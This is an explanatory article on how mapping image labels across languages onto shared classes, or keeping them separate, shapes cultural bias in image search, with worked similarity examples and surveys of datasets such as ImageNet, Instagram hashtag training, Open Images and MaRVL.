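# How merging or separating labels across languages shapes cultural bias in image search

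## What is label normalisation, and where does image search use it?

Label normalisation means mapping different words onto one shared meaning, so that a computer system treats them as the same label. In image search, the words often come from different languages, such as the English "house" and the Thai บ้าน (*baan*). The builder of an image-search model can tie both words to a single category of pictures, or let each word keep the pictures that its own speakers associate with it. That choice affects what appears when someone in Boston types "house" and someone in Bangkok types บ้าน. People who work on search disagree about whether the two users should get the same pictures.

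Researchers tend to expect an image search system to respond to a query's meaning, whatever its language. *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues, 2025) describes the expected system as "agnostic to the language or cultural origin of the query". But translations often differ in what they bring to mind. *MURAL* (Jain and Yang, 2021) gives the example of "wedding", which in English suggests a white dress and a tuxedo, while the Hindi शादी more readily suggests a bride in vibrant colours and a groom in a sherwani, a long formal coat. A person searching in Hindi probably wants the second kind of picture. Similarly, the Thai word บ้าน means "house" but also covers much of what English speakers mean by "home".

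### Labelled images

A labelled image is a picture stored with text about it. The text, or label, may be a single word from a list, a hashtag or a whole sentence. Image-search models learn from millions or billions of these pairs, and the text reflects the language and surroundings of whoever wrote it.

Some labels come from paid annotators. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs that became the field's standard test, workers checked candidate pictures against synsets. A synset is a set of synonyms for one meaning in WordNet, an English lexical database. The English list of meanings therefore existed before anyone chose a picture. Other labels start as hashtags, which social network users pick for their followers and engineers later convert into categories. The largest supply is alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image for people who use screen readers. Google gives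 website owners "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" as an example of good alt text. Much alt text is worse than that, but it is free and there are billions of examples.

OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that much later work builds on, learned from about 400 million image-text pairs from the public web. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. Labels can also come from search logs, as in *Graph-RISE* (2019), where a Google system learned from images paired with search queries.

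### From a label to a page of results

Two designs turn labelled images into a search tool, and language enters them at different points.

A classifier has a fixed list of classes and gives each picture a score for each class. Google's documentation *Image Labeling* describes a service that offers app developers more than 10,000 labels. Its sample results for one sports photograph include "stadium" with a confidence of 0.96 and "soccer player" with 0.90. To build a search, engineers run the classifier over every picture once and store the scores. When someone types a word, the software finds the matching class and sorts the pictures by their score for it. Google brought this approach to people's own photo collections in 2013. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes automatic tags for thousands of concepts, such as flowers, jet skis and turtles, which the software combined with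 any text already attached to the photos.

The classifier can only assign classes that are on its list. If the list has no class for *yalı*, a traditional Turkish waterside house, the classifier cannot match photographs to that query. Photographs of yalıs can at best score well under "house", and whether they do depends on the pictures labelled "house" in the training data.

A dual encoder matches text to images without a list of labels. It has two networks, one for text and one for images, and each turns its input into an embedding, a series of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. For text-to-image retrieval, the software embeds all the pictures in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and ranks the pictures by how close they are to the query. CLIP, a dual encoder, accepts any text as a query, but its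 embedding of a word that was rare in its training data may be close to arbitrary.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings of two numbers, *a* = (a₁, a₂) and *b* = (b₁, b₂), the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|*a*| × |*b*|), where |*a*| = √(a₁² + a₂²).

The result is 1 when both point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect of language. Suppose that a model places "house" at (4, 3) and บ้าน at (3, 4), both of length 5, and that the index holds three pictures:

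| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "house" | Similarity to บ้าน |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick house with a lawn | (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wooden house on stilts | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Train | (3, −4) | 0.00 | −0.28 |

The similarity between "house" and the brick house is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.80. Both queries rank the train last, so in that sense the model handles both words correctly. But the two houses change places between the queries, even though the similarity between the two words is 0.96, which is nearly perfect. With millions of candidate pictures and room for perhaps twenty on the screen, a gap of that size between the words could change most of the pictures a person sees.

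### Four things to do with labels in many languages

The strictest form of normalisation maps every word onto a shared class. Each label in Google's service carries an ID from the Knowledge Graph, the company's database of people, places and things, and the ID stays the same in every language. Google Cloud tells developers they can use these IDs to link labels across languages. Wikimedia Commons' *Structured data/Modeling/Depiction* describes a similar scheme for the media library behind Wikipedia, in which contributors attach "depicts" statements to a file. Each statement points to an item in Wikidata, a database whose items have names in many languages. A photograph tagged with the item for "house" can then turn up in a search for the Thai word บ้าน, although the site's search also falls back on captions, categories and other plain text.

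If a search engine uses only the shared class, the queries "house" and บ้าน return the same pictures in the same order. That is very useful to a Thai speaker when few pictures carry Thai labels. But the pictures labelled with either word are now in one pool, and if most of them came from English-language sources, a search for บ้าน will mostly show what those sources call a "house". Translating whole captions has a similar effect. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated the captions of 128 million web images into English before training on a selection of them. This lets in pictures from other languages but discards the original words, and the researchers acknowledge that a translation can be too literal and lose the richness of the phrasing.

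Cross-lingual alignment is a looser kind of normalisation. It leaves the words unchanged but trains the model to give sentences with the same meaning nearly the same embedding. MURAL, the Google model that Jain and Yang describe, learned to match images to captions and sentences to their translations in more than 100 languages, using one text encoder for both tasks. Because more than 90% of image-text data on the web is in ten languages, the shared encoder was meant to transfer what the model had learned from those languages to the rest.

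In the two-number example, alignment pulls (3, 4) and (4, 3) together. If English captions far outnumber Thai ones, the Thai side will probably move most, and the brick house will come first for both queries. Some builders fix the direction by freezing the image side of an existing model and fitting a multilingual text encoder to it. This helps if the model had learned little about what บ้าน means, but if it had already learned the word from Thai photographs, some of what it learned is lost.

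Builders can also keep labels in their original languages. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model at Meta on captions that had not been translated. The software guesses the language of each alt text, then looks for matches in a list of concepts for that language only. One reason for separate lists is that the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" usually refers to a university in English text but means "with" in German. The lists determine which image-caption pairs enter the training set and in what proportion. A single model is then trained on all the captions, so it can still connect languages through the pictures the captions describe.

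Chuang and colleagues also compared separate lists with one merged list, using a small model. The model named 62.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the merged list and 64.7% with separate lists. Most of this gain seems to come from a second change, which gave each language its own limit on how many pairs a common concept may contribute. When the separate lists all used the English limit, accuracy was only 61.1%. On the multilingual tests, scores for the merged list and for separate lists with separate limits differed by less than one point. The merged list also joined words by spelling rather than meaning, so the comparison is weak evidence about normalisation proper. None of these scores measures whose houses appear first in search results.

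The fourth option, a common one, is to discard the non-English labels. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists language identification, "to retain captions in a target language", among the typical cleaning steps for this kind of data. Chuang and colleagues report that most variants of CLIP rely on English-only selection. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that English captions make up about a third of a raw web crawl but the majority of popular training sets such as LAION-5B.

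Some of that loss comes from quality filtering rather than an explicit language rule. Dataset builders often use an existing model to score how well each caption fits its picture, then drop the pairs with low scores. If that model was trained mainly on English, a photograph of a house correctly captioned บ้าน may get a low score and be dropped as noise.

A model trained on almost no Thai must still process Thai queries such as บ้าน ("house"). Saengsukhiran and colleagues tested this kind of situation by giving models a word in one of several languages and three pictures: the right object from another culture, a wrong object from the culture of the query's language, and something unrelated to either. For the Thai word for "train", the second picture might show a Thai dance. CLIP chose the right object in 51% of trials, the wrong but culturally linked picture in 41%, and the unrelated picture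 in only 8%, so it was not simply guessing. The researchers call the tendency to choose the culturally linked picture association bias, and trace it to CLIP's poor handling of non-Latin scripts. Discarding Thai labels therefore does not make a model treat บ้าน like "house", because a model that has seen almost no Thai may treat the word as meaning little more than "something Thai".

### What else a search engine uses

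Everything so far concerns the model. A commercial search engine adds a good deal more, and the companies publish the outlines of it.

Google says it interprets images by combining alt text with computer vision and the contents of the surrounding page. It also uses captions and image titles, and says filenames give "very light clues". It advises owners of multilingual sites to translate the filenames too. A photograph of a building on a Thai property site therefore appears with Thai text around it, regardless of how a vision model classifies the building.

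For search in general, Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists these ranking factors: the words of the query and their synonyms, the relevance, quality and usability of pages, aggregated data on how people interact with results, and the user's location, past searches and settings. A search in French returns French-language results, and a search for "football" is likely to bring up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. Google intends the same word to return different results for different users, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' ideal of a search that ignores cultural origin. Google also tells consumers that the weight of each factor varies with the query, but it does not give the weights.

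Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) lists Bing's main ranking parameters in rough order of importance: relevance, quality and credibility, user engagement, freshness, location and language, and page load time. Location and language covers the user's country and city, where the page is hosted, the page's language and the location of its other visitors. Microsoft says image results generally follow the same parameters as web results. Image search is also becoming more personalised. Kellett (2026), in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, announced a browsable Google Images home page that adapts to a person's interests, at first for signed-in desktop users in the United States, in English.

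This mixture still includes shared classes. In *What Google sees in an image* (November 2026), the search-marketing agency RESONEO reported that pictures from Google's Gemini carried up to 100 scored labels each, headed by Knowledge Graph entities. This is evidence of how Google describes pictures, but much weaker evidence of how it ranks them.

The model is also not fully separate from the other signals, because it can be trained on user clicks. In *Graph-RISE*, Google's engineers recorded how often users selected both of two images that a text search had returned together. They used these "co-click" rates to link pairs of images, and training then moved the embeddings of linked images closer together.

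A results page full of Thai houses for บ้าน is therefore weak evidence about the image model. The engine could produce the same page from Thai text, Thai hosting and Thai clicks, even if the model placed บ้าน and "house" at the same point. A test that isolates the model needs a fixed set of pictures, with the other signals switched off.

### Two kinds of harm

The word "bias" covers two complaints about image search that are easy to run together.

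One form of cultural bias is poorer service for some groups. Suppose an index holds 100 photographs of houses, 80 from the United States and 20 from Thailand, and a search for "house" finds all of the American ones but only 5 of the Thai ones. Recall, the share of relevant images that a search finds, is 85% overall but only 25% for the Thai photographs. This hurts people whose pictures are not found and people whose language the model reads badly. Researchers can measure the gap if they know where each picture comes from, as they do with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world that records each household's country and income.

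The other complaint is that the results give a narrow picture of what is normal. Even if engineers repair the model so that it finds all 100 houses, the first twenty results may all be American, because recall does not depend on order. Every result is correct, but the visual prototype (the typical picture that a word calls up for a group of people, or that a model scores highest for it) is still skewed. Everyday objects have this problem as much as weddings do. Nguyen and colleagues show that even stoves look very different in English and non-English web data, so a model trained only on the English pairs learns just part of the range of stoves.

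Fixing one harm can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Mapping บ้าน to the class "house" may make search work for Thai speakers but also give them another culture's prototype of a house. Keeping the labels separate may show them Thai houses, while results for English searches stay the same. Users can add a cultural descriptor (an explicit mention of a country or culture), as in "house in Thailand", but this helps only those who already know what is missing. Americans looking for American houses rarely have to name the country.

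## Do words for the same thing call up the same pictures in every language?

Label normalisation is based on the assumption that a word and its translation name the same set of things. This is roughly true of many everyday nouns but not of others, and it can fail in three ways.

Words in two languages may differ in range, so that one covers things the other leaves out. They may cover the same things but have different visual prototypes, as "wedding" and शादी do. Or one language may have no word for the thing, as English has none for the yalı. A better dictionary can fix a difference in range, and adding classes can cover a missing concept. Neither helps when the prototypes differ, because the translation is already correct.

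### "Child" in four languages

English "child" has two common senses, a young person and somebody's son or daughter. The second has no age limit, so a woman of 80 can have a child of 55. Thai has a word for each: เด็ก (*dek*) is a young person and ลูก (*luk*) is someone's offspring. Suppose that a Thai family's album holds 100 portraits:

| Portraits | "child" | เด็ก | ลูก |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of friends' young children | yes | yes | no |
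| 20 of the family's own young children | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 of the family's grown-up sons and daughters | yes, as offspring | no | yes |

If a builder maps both Thai words onto the class "child", a search for either word returns all 100 portraits. The results for เด็ก then include 20 adults, and the results for ลูก include 60 children from other families. With separate classes, the searches would return 80 and 40 portraits, all correct.

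WordNet has a synset for each of the two senses of "child", so a careful builder could match each Thai word to the right one. The English labels are harder to sort, because a hashtag with "child" in it rarely shows which sense its writer meant. Most pictures labelled "child" probably show young people, so the error would be smaller than in this album.

Spanish also has separate words for offspring (*hijo*, *hija*) and young people (*niño*, *niña*), and it marks gender in both. *Niña* means a girl, while *niño* can mean a boy or a child of unstated sex. Hindi has a similar pair in बच्चा (*baccha*) and बच्ची (*bacchi*). If a builder maps *niño* to "child", people looking for boys will also see girls, but mapping it to "boy" will hide girls from people looking for any child.

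Annotation rules can introduce the same distinction into English. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) reprints the instructions for Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages. The instructions told captioners to prefer "young boy" to "young child", and "girl" to "child". Because the captioners were following these instructions, a high count of gendered words in the English captions would not show that English speakers care a great deal about children's gender.

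### "House" and "home"

English speakers usually keep "house" for a building and use "home" for wherever someone lives, so a ninth-floor flat is a home but not a house. Spanish *casa*, like Thai บ้าน, mostly covers both, so someone living in that flat would still invite friends to *mi casa*. Spanish also has *hogar*, which refers more to the household and its warmth than to the building. Hindi speakers can use घर (*ghar*) for either the house or the home, and मकान (*makaan*) when they mean the building.

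Pictures labelled *casa* will include some kitchens and living rooms in blocks of flats. Mapping *casa* onto "house" adds these to a class where the pictures labelled in English probably show mostly the outsides of detached buildings. Mapping it onto "home" isn't clearly better, since American estate agents advertise those same detached buildings as "homes". No English label matches *casa* exactly, so any choice will give some users pictures they would not have labelled that way.

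These are differences in range. The contrast between a brick house and a wooden one on stilts is a difference in prototype.

### Same meaning, different picture

Pappas, Redi and colleagues (2016), in *Multilingual Visual Sentiment Concept Matching*, grouped tags from the photo-sharing site Flickr by meaning across 12 languages. Pictures tagged with the words for "traditional clothing" in four languages showed visibly different clothes. This is an extreme case, since "traditional" more or less means "traditional here". Pictures tagged "stove" or "house" ought to vary less.

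Pappas and colleagues also found that few tags matched exactly after translation. Of 781 German concepts translated into English, only 39 matched a Dutch concept and 23 a Chinese one. But the tags were adjective-noun pairs, such as "happy dog", which people have little reason to repeat word for word. The overlap should be much higher for single nouns.

Some skewed prototypes come from habits that captioners share across languages, not from translation. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch and German crowd workers, like English captioners, mention ethnicity disproportionately often when the person in a picture is not white. If captioners write "a child" under a picture of a white girl and "an Asian child" under a picture of another girl, a model can learn to associate "child" with white children. Comparing the three languages would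 not reveal this bias, because all three share it.

### Concepts chosen by native speakers

A translated list of classes contains only the concepts its original compilers chose. In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) examined how far ImageNet's concepts apply outside English by counting the languages in which each concept has a Wikipedia page. Most of the concepts had pages in 30 languages or fewer, and those languages were mainly Eurasian. This is a rough measure, because a small Wikipedia edition may lack an article on something its readers see every day.

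The list also fits English speakers imperfectly, because its labels are often more specific than the words they use. Of the 1,000 classes in the standard test, 147 are kinds of dog. Across a sample of 447 concepts, the ImageNet labels averaged 10.6 steps down WordNet's hierarchy, while the words people used for the same pictures averaged 8.9. People say "dog" where the list has "Blenheim spaniel". How specific people are also depends on what they know. English speakers called a *koto*, a Japanese stringed instrument, an "instrument", while the researchers expected Japanese speakers to call it a *koto*.

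Liu and colleagues then built an alternative, MaRVL, in Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese. They started with 18 broad fields, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that covers languages around the world. For each language, five native speakers proposed 5 to 10 concepts per field that were common in their culture. The researchers kept up to about five of the most popular concepts per field, each with at least two votes. Native speakers then searched the web for 12 pictures of each concept, with instructions to choose what was common or representative among speakers of the language. The researchers dropped concepts with fewer than eight usable pictures, which left 429.

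The English WordNet lacked about 21% of these concepts, ranging from 8% for Swahili to 30% for Tamil. The missing concepts include *yağlı güreş* (Turkish oil wrestling), dosa (a South Indian pancake) and 四合院 (*siheyuan*, a Chinese house built around a courtyard). A Chinese translation of WordNet would therefore have no class for the siheyuan.

The researchers asked for concepts specific to a culture, and still only 21% were missing from WordNet, so that figure doesn't estimate the share for vocabulary in general. The choices also depended on a handful of people per language, and some of the hired workers lived in North America or Western Europe. For prototypes, it matters more that annotators from different cultures tended to pick visually different pictures for the same concept.

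An experiment on the Chinese part of MaRVL shows why translating the words is not enough. Each test item gives a model two pictures and a sentence, and the model must decide whether the sentence is true, so guessing gives 50%. To remove the language barrier, the researchers translated the Chinese sentences into English by hand. Seven models from around 2021 scored 60–65% on these translations, compared with 71–74% on a similar English test. The gap of about ten points comes from unfamiliar concepts and pictures, though some of it may reflect harder sentences. The language barrier had a larger effect, with the two multilingual models losing about 16 points when the researchers translated English test sentences into Chinese. Newer models would score higher on all of these tests, but unfamiliar content and unfamiliar language remain separate difficulties.

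### How closely do everyday words align?

MaRVL's annotators looked for cultural differences, so the dataset can't show how common those differences are. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) took 1,010 ordinary meanings in 41 languages and measured whether people use the translations in similar contexts.

They worked with word embeddings computed from each language's Wikipedia, in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. To compare "beautiful" with French *beau*, the software finds the 100 nearest neighbours of "beautiful" in English and translates them into French. It then calculates the correlation *r* between the neighbours' similarities to "beautiful" and their translations' similarities to *beau*. After repeating the process from French to English, it averages the two:

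alignment = (*r*(English → French) + *r*(French → English)) / 2.

A value of 1 means that the similarities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In this case the alignment from English is low. "Colourful" and "beautiful" have a similarity of 0.55, but the French words *multicolore* and *beau* have a similarity of only 0.22.

Words for numbers, units of time and close relatives scored highest, with words such as "daughter", "son" and "week" between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "wind" 0.38, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28, while "feather" and "branch" reached only 0.12. Even English compared with itself, using two different collections of text, averaged only 0.53, so "dog" and "food" align rather well by comparison.

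Concrete words aligned no better than abstract ones. Languages whose speakers have similar cultures aligned more closely, even after the researchers controlled for shared ancestry and geographic distance, so the mismatches are not just noise. The words came from a database of northern Eurasian languages, so the study is weak evidence about most of Africa, the Americas and Southeast Asia.

The study also looked only at text. "Daughter" aligns very well because family terms form a tidy system, yet a photograph of a daughter could show almost any girl or woman. "Dog" aligns less well, perhaps because people write different things about dogs, but Finnish and Spanish speakers would probably not disagree much about which photographs show one. A low score is a reason to check the pictures under two labels, but it doesn't establish that the pictures differ.

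In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared 10,000 words in 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. This result is more reassuring for things one can photograph. When they sorted the words into ten groups by concreteness, the correlation between a group's concreteness and its similarity across languages was 0.82. In English essays by 38,500 learners with different native languages, the correlation was 0.78.

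Thompson and colleagues looked only at each word's 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues compared each word with all the others. Their larger sample makes the advantage of concrete words more credible. But single words can vary a lot even when the averages of ten groups are correlated, and even basic words such as "water" and "sun" were more alike in languages spoken near each other.

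Research on translating words through images provides some counter-evidence. In *Learning Translations via Images with a Massively Multilingual Image Dataset*, Hewitt, Ippolito and colleagues (2018) collected images for about 10,000 words in each of 100 languages and used them to find translations. They predicted from the images how concrete each word was, which helped them tell when the method was likely to work, and used this to consistently improve a strong text-based translation system. This could not have succeeded if translations called up unrelated pictures, but the pictures need not be the same. Two sets of house pictures can look quite different and still resemble each other more than either resembles a set of train pictures.

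### What people mention in the same photograph

Even words with the same range and the same prototype can collect different pictures, because a photograph shows many things and a caption names only a few. Berger and Ponti measured this in 31 of Crossmodal-3600's languages. They translated the captions into English by machine and calculated how often people mentioned each kind of thing when it was visible:

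saliency = captions that mention the thing / all captions of that picture in that language.

Both Indonesian captions for a photograph of Balinese dancers mentioned dancers (a saliency of 1), but only one of the three Dutch captions did. A search for "dancer" that relied on the Dutch captions could easily miss the photograph.

Much of the pattern was the same in all the languages. Captions mentioned visible animals, food and people about two thirds of the time, and jewellery only 7%. In every language, people preferred words like "chair" to broader ones like "furniture" or narrower ones like "armchair". Mentions of the background, especially the sky, varied most. Neighbouring and related languages were somewhat more alike, but the correlations were weak (0.34 for geographic distance and 0.26 for ancestry).

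Crossmodal-3600 had only two annotators per language, so a difference between two languages could come down to a few people's habits. Berger and Ponti therefore also compared English and Japanese captions for about 120,000 photographs, each with roughly five captions per language. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.1 times as often as the English ones, and the English captions mentioned buildings 1.4 times as often as the Japanese ones. If this holds for houses, the same photograph is more likely to be labeled "house" in English than to get the equivalent label in Japanese. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The English captioners had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, while the Japanese captioners had to write a single sentence of more than 15 characters.

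Where a photograph was taken also mattered. In all 31 languages, captions of pictures taken in Japan included more named objects than captions of pictures from English-speaking places. Comparing Japanese captions of Japanese streets with English captions of American ones would therefore make this effect of location look like an effect of language.

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, asked how much a second or third language adds to a set of image captions. They translated Crossmodal-3600 captions in seven languages into English and extracted the objects, merging different words for the same thing. Sets of captions in one language named an average of 2.98 different objects per picture, while sets that mixed languages named 4.35, or 46% more.

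That figure probably overstates the effect of language. In a smaller study, Ye and colleagues had ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan caption the same 30 pictures. Combining English captions with Japanese ones gave only 8.4% more objects than combining them with more English captions, so another American could have added most of what a Japanese speaker did.

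The differences survive translation to some extent. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a captioning model on translated captions from one language at a time, and each version did best on captions from its own language. Yet a simple classifier guessed a translated caption's original language correctly only 16.4% of the time, against 14.3% for chance. The researchers ran this check to show that the translator had left no traces that identified the original language. The result also suggests that the content of a single caption reveals little about its writer's language, and that the differences appear mainly over large numbers of captions.

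People who share a language often use different words for the same thing. Thompson and colleagues drew on a study in which speakers of six languages named 750 pictures. All the Spanish speakers called a clothes hanger a *percha*, and 77% of the English speakers called it a "hanger", but only 33% of the Italian speakers gave the most common Italian answer, *appendino*. A builder who maps *percha*, "hanger" and *appendino* onto one class has translated correctly but missed the words that two thirds of the Italian speakers used.

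## How are labels in many languages merged into one list of classes?

People who build one list of classes for every language usually start with an English list and fit everything else to it. They can't check billions of labels by hand, so they rely on word databases, matching rules and paid workers. The details of these methods determine which foreign words and pictures are included.

### ImageNet: other languages as search terms

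In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures each for most of the roughly 80,000 noun synsets in WordNet. Their first version had 3.2 million pictures for 5,247 synsets. It included mammals, vehicles and furniture, but not yet buildings.

For each synset, the team sent the English synonyms to several image search engines. A poster about the project, ImageNet (2009), lists them as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also built longer queries from WordNet's definitions, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet". It then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets in those languages. The searches returned an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset, not counting duplicates.

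Only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time, so people had to check them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the pictures and the synset's definition and marked the pictures that matched it. Several people voted on each picture, and a hard class such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". An independent group checked 80 synsets of mammals and vehicles and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

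The foreign words therefore helped find pictures but did not affect the definition of the class. A Dutch query for "sofa" might be *bank*, which can also mean a bench or a financial institution. Workers checking the results against the definition of "sofa" would throw out the benches, even though a Dutch speaker had correctly labelled them *bank*. The builder of a "sofa" class wants this, but it removes from the dataset any difference between what the Dutch and English words cover.

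Translated queries can still widen the prototype, because a picture of a sofa from a Chinese website stays in the class if it fits the definition. Deng and colleagues don't report how many pictures came from queries in each language, so it is hard to know how much translation helped.

### Instagram hashtags

Meta's SWAG models learned from 3.6 billion public Instagram photos by predicting the hashtags that people had given them. Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, began with hashtags that users in the United States had posted more than once. A short program then looked up each hashtag in the English WordNet:

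1. It drops hashtags of fewer than three characters.
2. It reduces the rest to their dictionary form, so #dogs becomes "dog". It also tries splitting each hashtag in two, so #polarbear becomes "polar bear".
3. It collects every sense of the resulting words that WordNet files under animals, artefacts, food, natural objects, plants or events.
4. It drops hashtags with no such sense, and puts hashtags with exactly the same set of senses into one class.

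Under these rules, #eggplant and #aubergine share a class, and #newyork is excluded. About 75,000 hashtags became about 27,000 classes. "House" and "home" probably remain separate, since WordNet gives them different sets of senses.

The team then collected photos with at least one of these hashtags from every country except a few excluded for legal reasons, and discarded all the other hashtags. Because the team didn't translate any hashtags, a photo tagged only #บ้าน is left out of the training set, and a photo tagged both #บ้าน and #house is labeled "house".

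A foreign hashtag that is spelled like an English noun causes a different problem. Spanish speakers may tag a photo of bread #pan, which the program cannot distinguish from the English word for a cooking pan, so the photo becomes a training example for the wrong class. Chuang and colleagues' separate lists for each language, described earlier, avoid this problem when the software identifies the language correctly.

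The program doesn't choose between English senses either, so #crane covers both the bird and the machine. Words for people should mostly drop out, because they fall under a WordNet heading that is not on the list. Yet the trained model often predicts #kid for photos of young children and #elder for photos of people in their eighties. Those hashtags presumably stayed in because "kid" also means a young goat and "elder" also means a shrub.

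Most photos have several hashtags. If a photo has *K* of them, each one's class gets a target of 1/*K* and every other class gets 0. For a photo tagged #house, #dog and #bicycle, the targets are therefore 1/3 each. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −(1/*K*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₖ],

where the *p* values are the probabilities that the model gives to the photo's *K* classes. The loss for this photo is lowest when the model predicts 1/3 for each. A house with two other hashtags thus pulls less strongly on the class "house" than a house with that hashtag alone.

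Singh and colleagues also evened out the classes by sampling photos in inverse proportion to the square root of a hashtag's frequency. A hashtag with a million photos then appears about 10 times as often in training as one with 10,000, instead of 100 times. They repeated photos with the rarest hashtags even more often. This balances the classes but not the countries within each class, so a Thai stilt house tagged #house gets no extra weight for being unusual.

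The researchers acknowledge that their models work less well in countries where people don't speak English, and blame the English hashtags. Accuracy ranged only from 65% to 70% on an internal set of millions of photos from 15 countries, but they found much larger gaps on Dollar Street. The internal test measures how well the model recognizes what is in a photo, but not which country's houses it ranks first.

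### Codes instead of words

The 20,638 classes in Open Images, Google's public collection of about 9 million photos, have the same kind of language-neutral codes that Google's image-labelling service uses. Google's code for "stadium", for example, is /m/019cfy.

A neutral code prevents confusion between words, but someone still has to decide which things get a class, and a thing that isn't on the list has no code in any language. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) took 19,794 classes from JFT, an internal Google dataset. Google Cloud returns the names of its image labels only in English and leaves any translation to the developer.

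The team avoided one source of bias by collecting photos from Flickr without searching for particular words. People could not check every photo against almost 20,000 classes, so image classifiers trained on JFT proposed labels and people answered yes or no. For the test photos, people saw only the labels that a classifier had scored above 0.5. If the classifier gave a photo of a stilt house 0.3 for "house", nobody would have checked that label, and a later test could not count the photo as a house that a model had missed. For the training photos, the team sampled labels from the whole range of scores, which would catch some of these cases.

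Cultural differences also appeared when annotators drew boxes around objects. In some parts of the world, people asked to mark a "human hand" included the whole arm. This is not surprising, since some languages use one word for both, such as Russian рука (*ruka*). Kuznetsova and colleagues listed including the arm as a common mistake and showed annotators an example before they started. Consistent boxes make a detector easier to train, but under this rule a search for рука will find only part of what a Russian speaker may mean.

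Open Images later let people type their own names for points in a picture. Its builders then used software to merge variants such as "bottle" and "flask" under one code. Separate codes would probably be more useful to someone searching for a hip flask.

### Carrying class names into other languages

The opposite task is to start with a finished English list and find names for its classes in other languages. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) did this for ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes in 100 languages, to test existing models rather than train new ones.

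Each ImageNet class has a WordNet ID, which the researchers looked up in BabelNet, a network that combines WordNets in dozens of languages with Wikipedia, Wikidata and other sources. For each language, they fetched all the words linked to that ID. They removed words identical to an English name for the class, because a model could recognise those from English. They also removed machine-translated words, then kept the first remaining word. If none remained, they dropped the class for that language.

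Working from IDs avoids choosing the wrong sense of some labels. ImageNet's "walking stick" is an insect, for example, but a translator who sees only the two words would probably choose the word for a cane. The researchers checked seven languages with native speakers or dictionaries and found an average error rate of 5.4%.

Coverage was much more uneven:

| Language | Classes kept, out of 1,000 |
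|---|---|
| Finnish | 973 |
| Thai | 896 |
| Chinese | 885 |
| Spanish | 845 |
| Indonesian | 463 |
| Hindi | 342 |
| Swahili | 220 |
| Xhosa | 35 |

These numbers mostly reflect the databases and the filtering rules. Languages with more text online tended to keep more classes, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Indonesian may also have lost some classes because it borrowed the English words for them. So the table doesn't show that Xhosa speakers lack words for the other 965 classes, although many of those are dog breeds for which few languages have an everyday name.

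Geigle and colleagues warn that a good score on these classes may overestimate how useful a model is in other cultures, because the classes tend to be Anglocentric. Keeping one word per class also discards synonyms, such as the other Italian names for a clothes hanger.

### Gabled houses and stilt houses

An invented example shows how merging can affect a minority's pictures. Suppose a model places every gabled house at (1, 0) and every stilt house at (0, 1). There are 900 photos with English tags, all of gabled houses, and 100 with Thai tags, 70 of stilt houses and 30 of gabled houses.

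The simplest way to represent a class is to average the embeddings of its pictures. If all 1,000 photos go into one class, the mean is (930/1,000, 70/1,000) = (0.93, 0.07), which has a length of √(0.93² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.933. The cosine similarity is then 0.93/0.933 ≈ 0.997 for a gabled house and 0.07/0.933 ≈ 0.075 for a stilt house. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Class | Mean | Gabled house | Stilt house |
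|---|---|---|---|
| English only | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Thai only | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.394 | 0.919 |
| Merged, every photo counts equally | (0.93, 0.07) | 0.997 | 0.075 |
| Merged, both languages count equally | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.880 | 0.474 |

With separate classes, a Thai search puts the stilt houses first. Merging reverses this, because English photos outnumber Thai ones by nine to one.

Giving the two languages equal weight doesn't change the order of the results, even though each Thai photo then counts nine times as much as an English one and the score of a stilt house rises more than sixfold. If the index holds these 1,000 photos, the first 930 results are gabled houses under either kind of merging.

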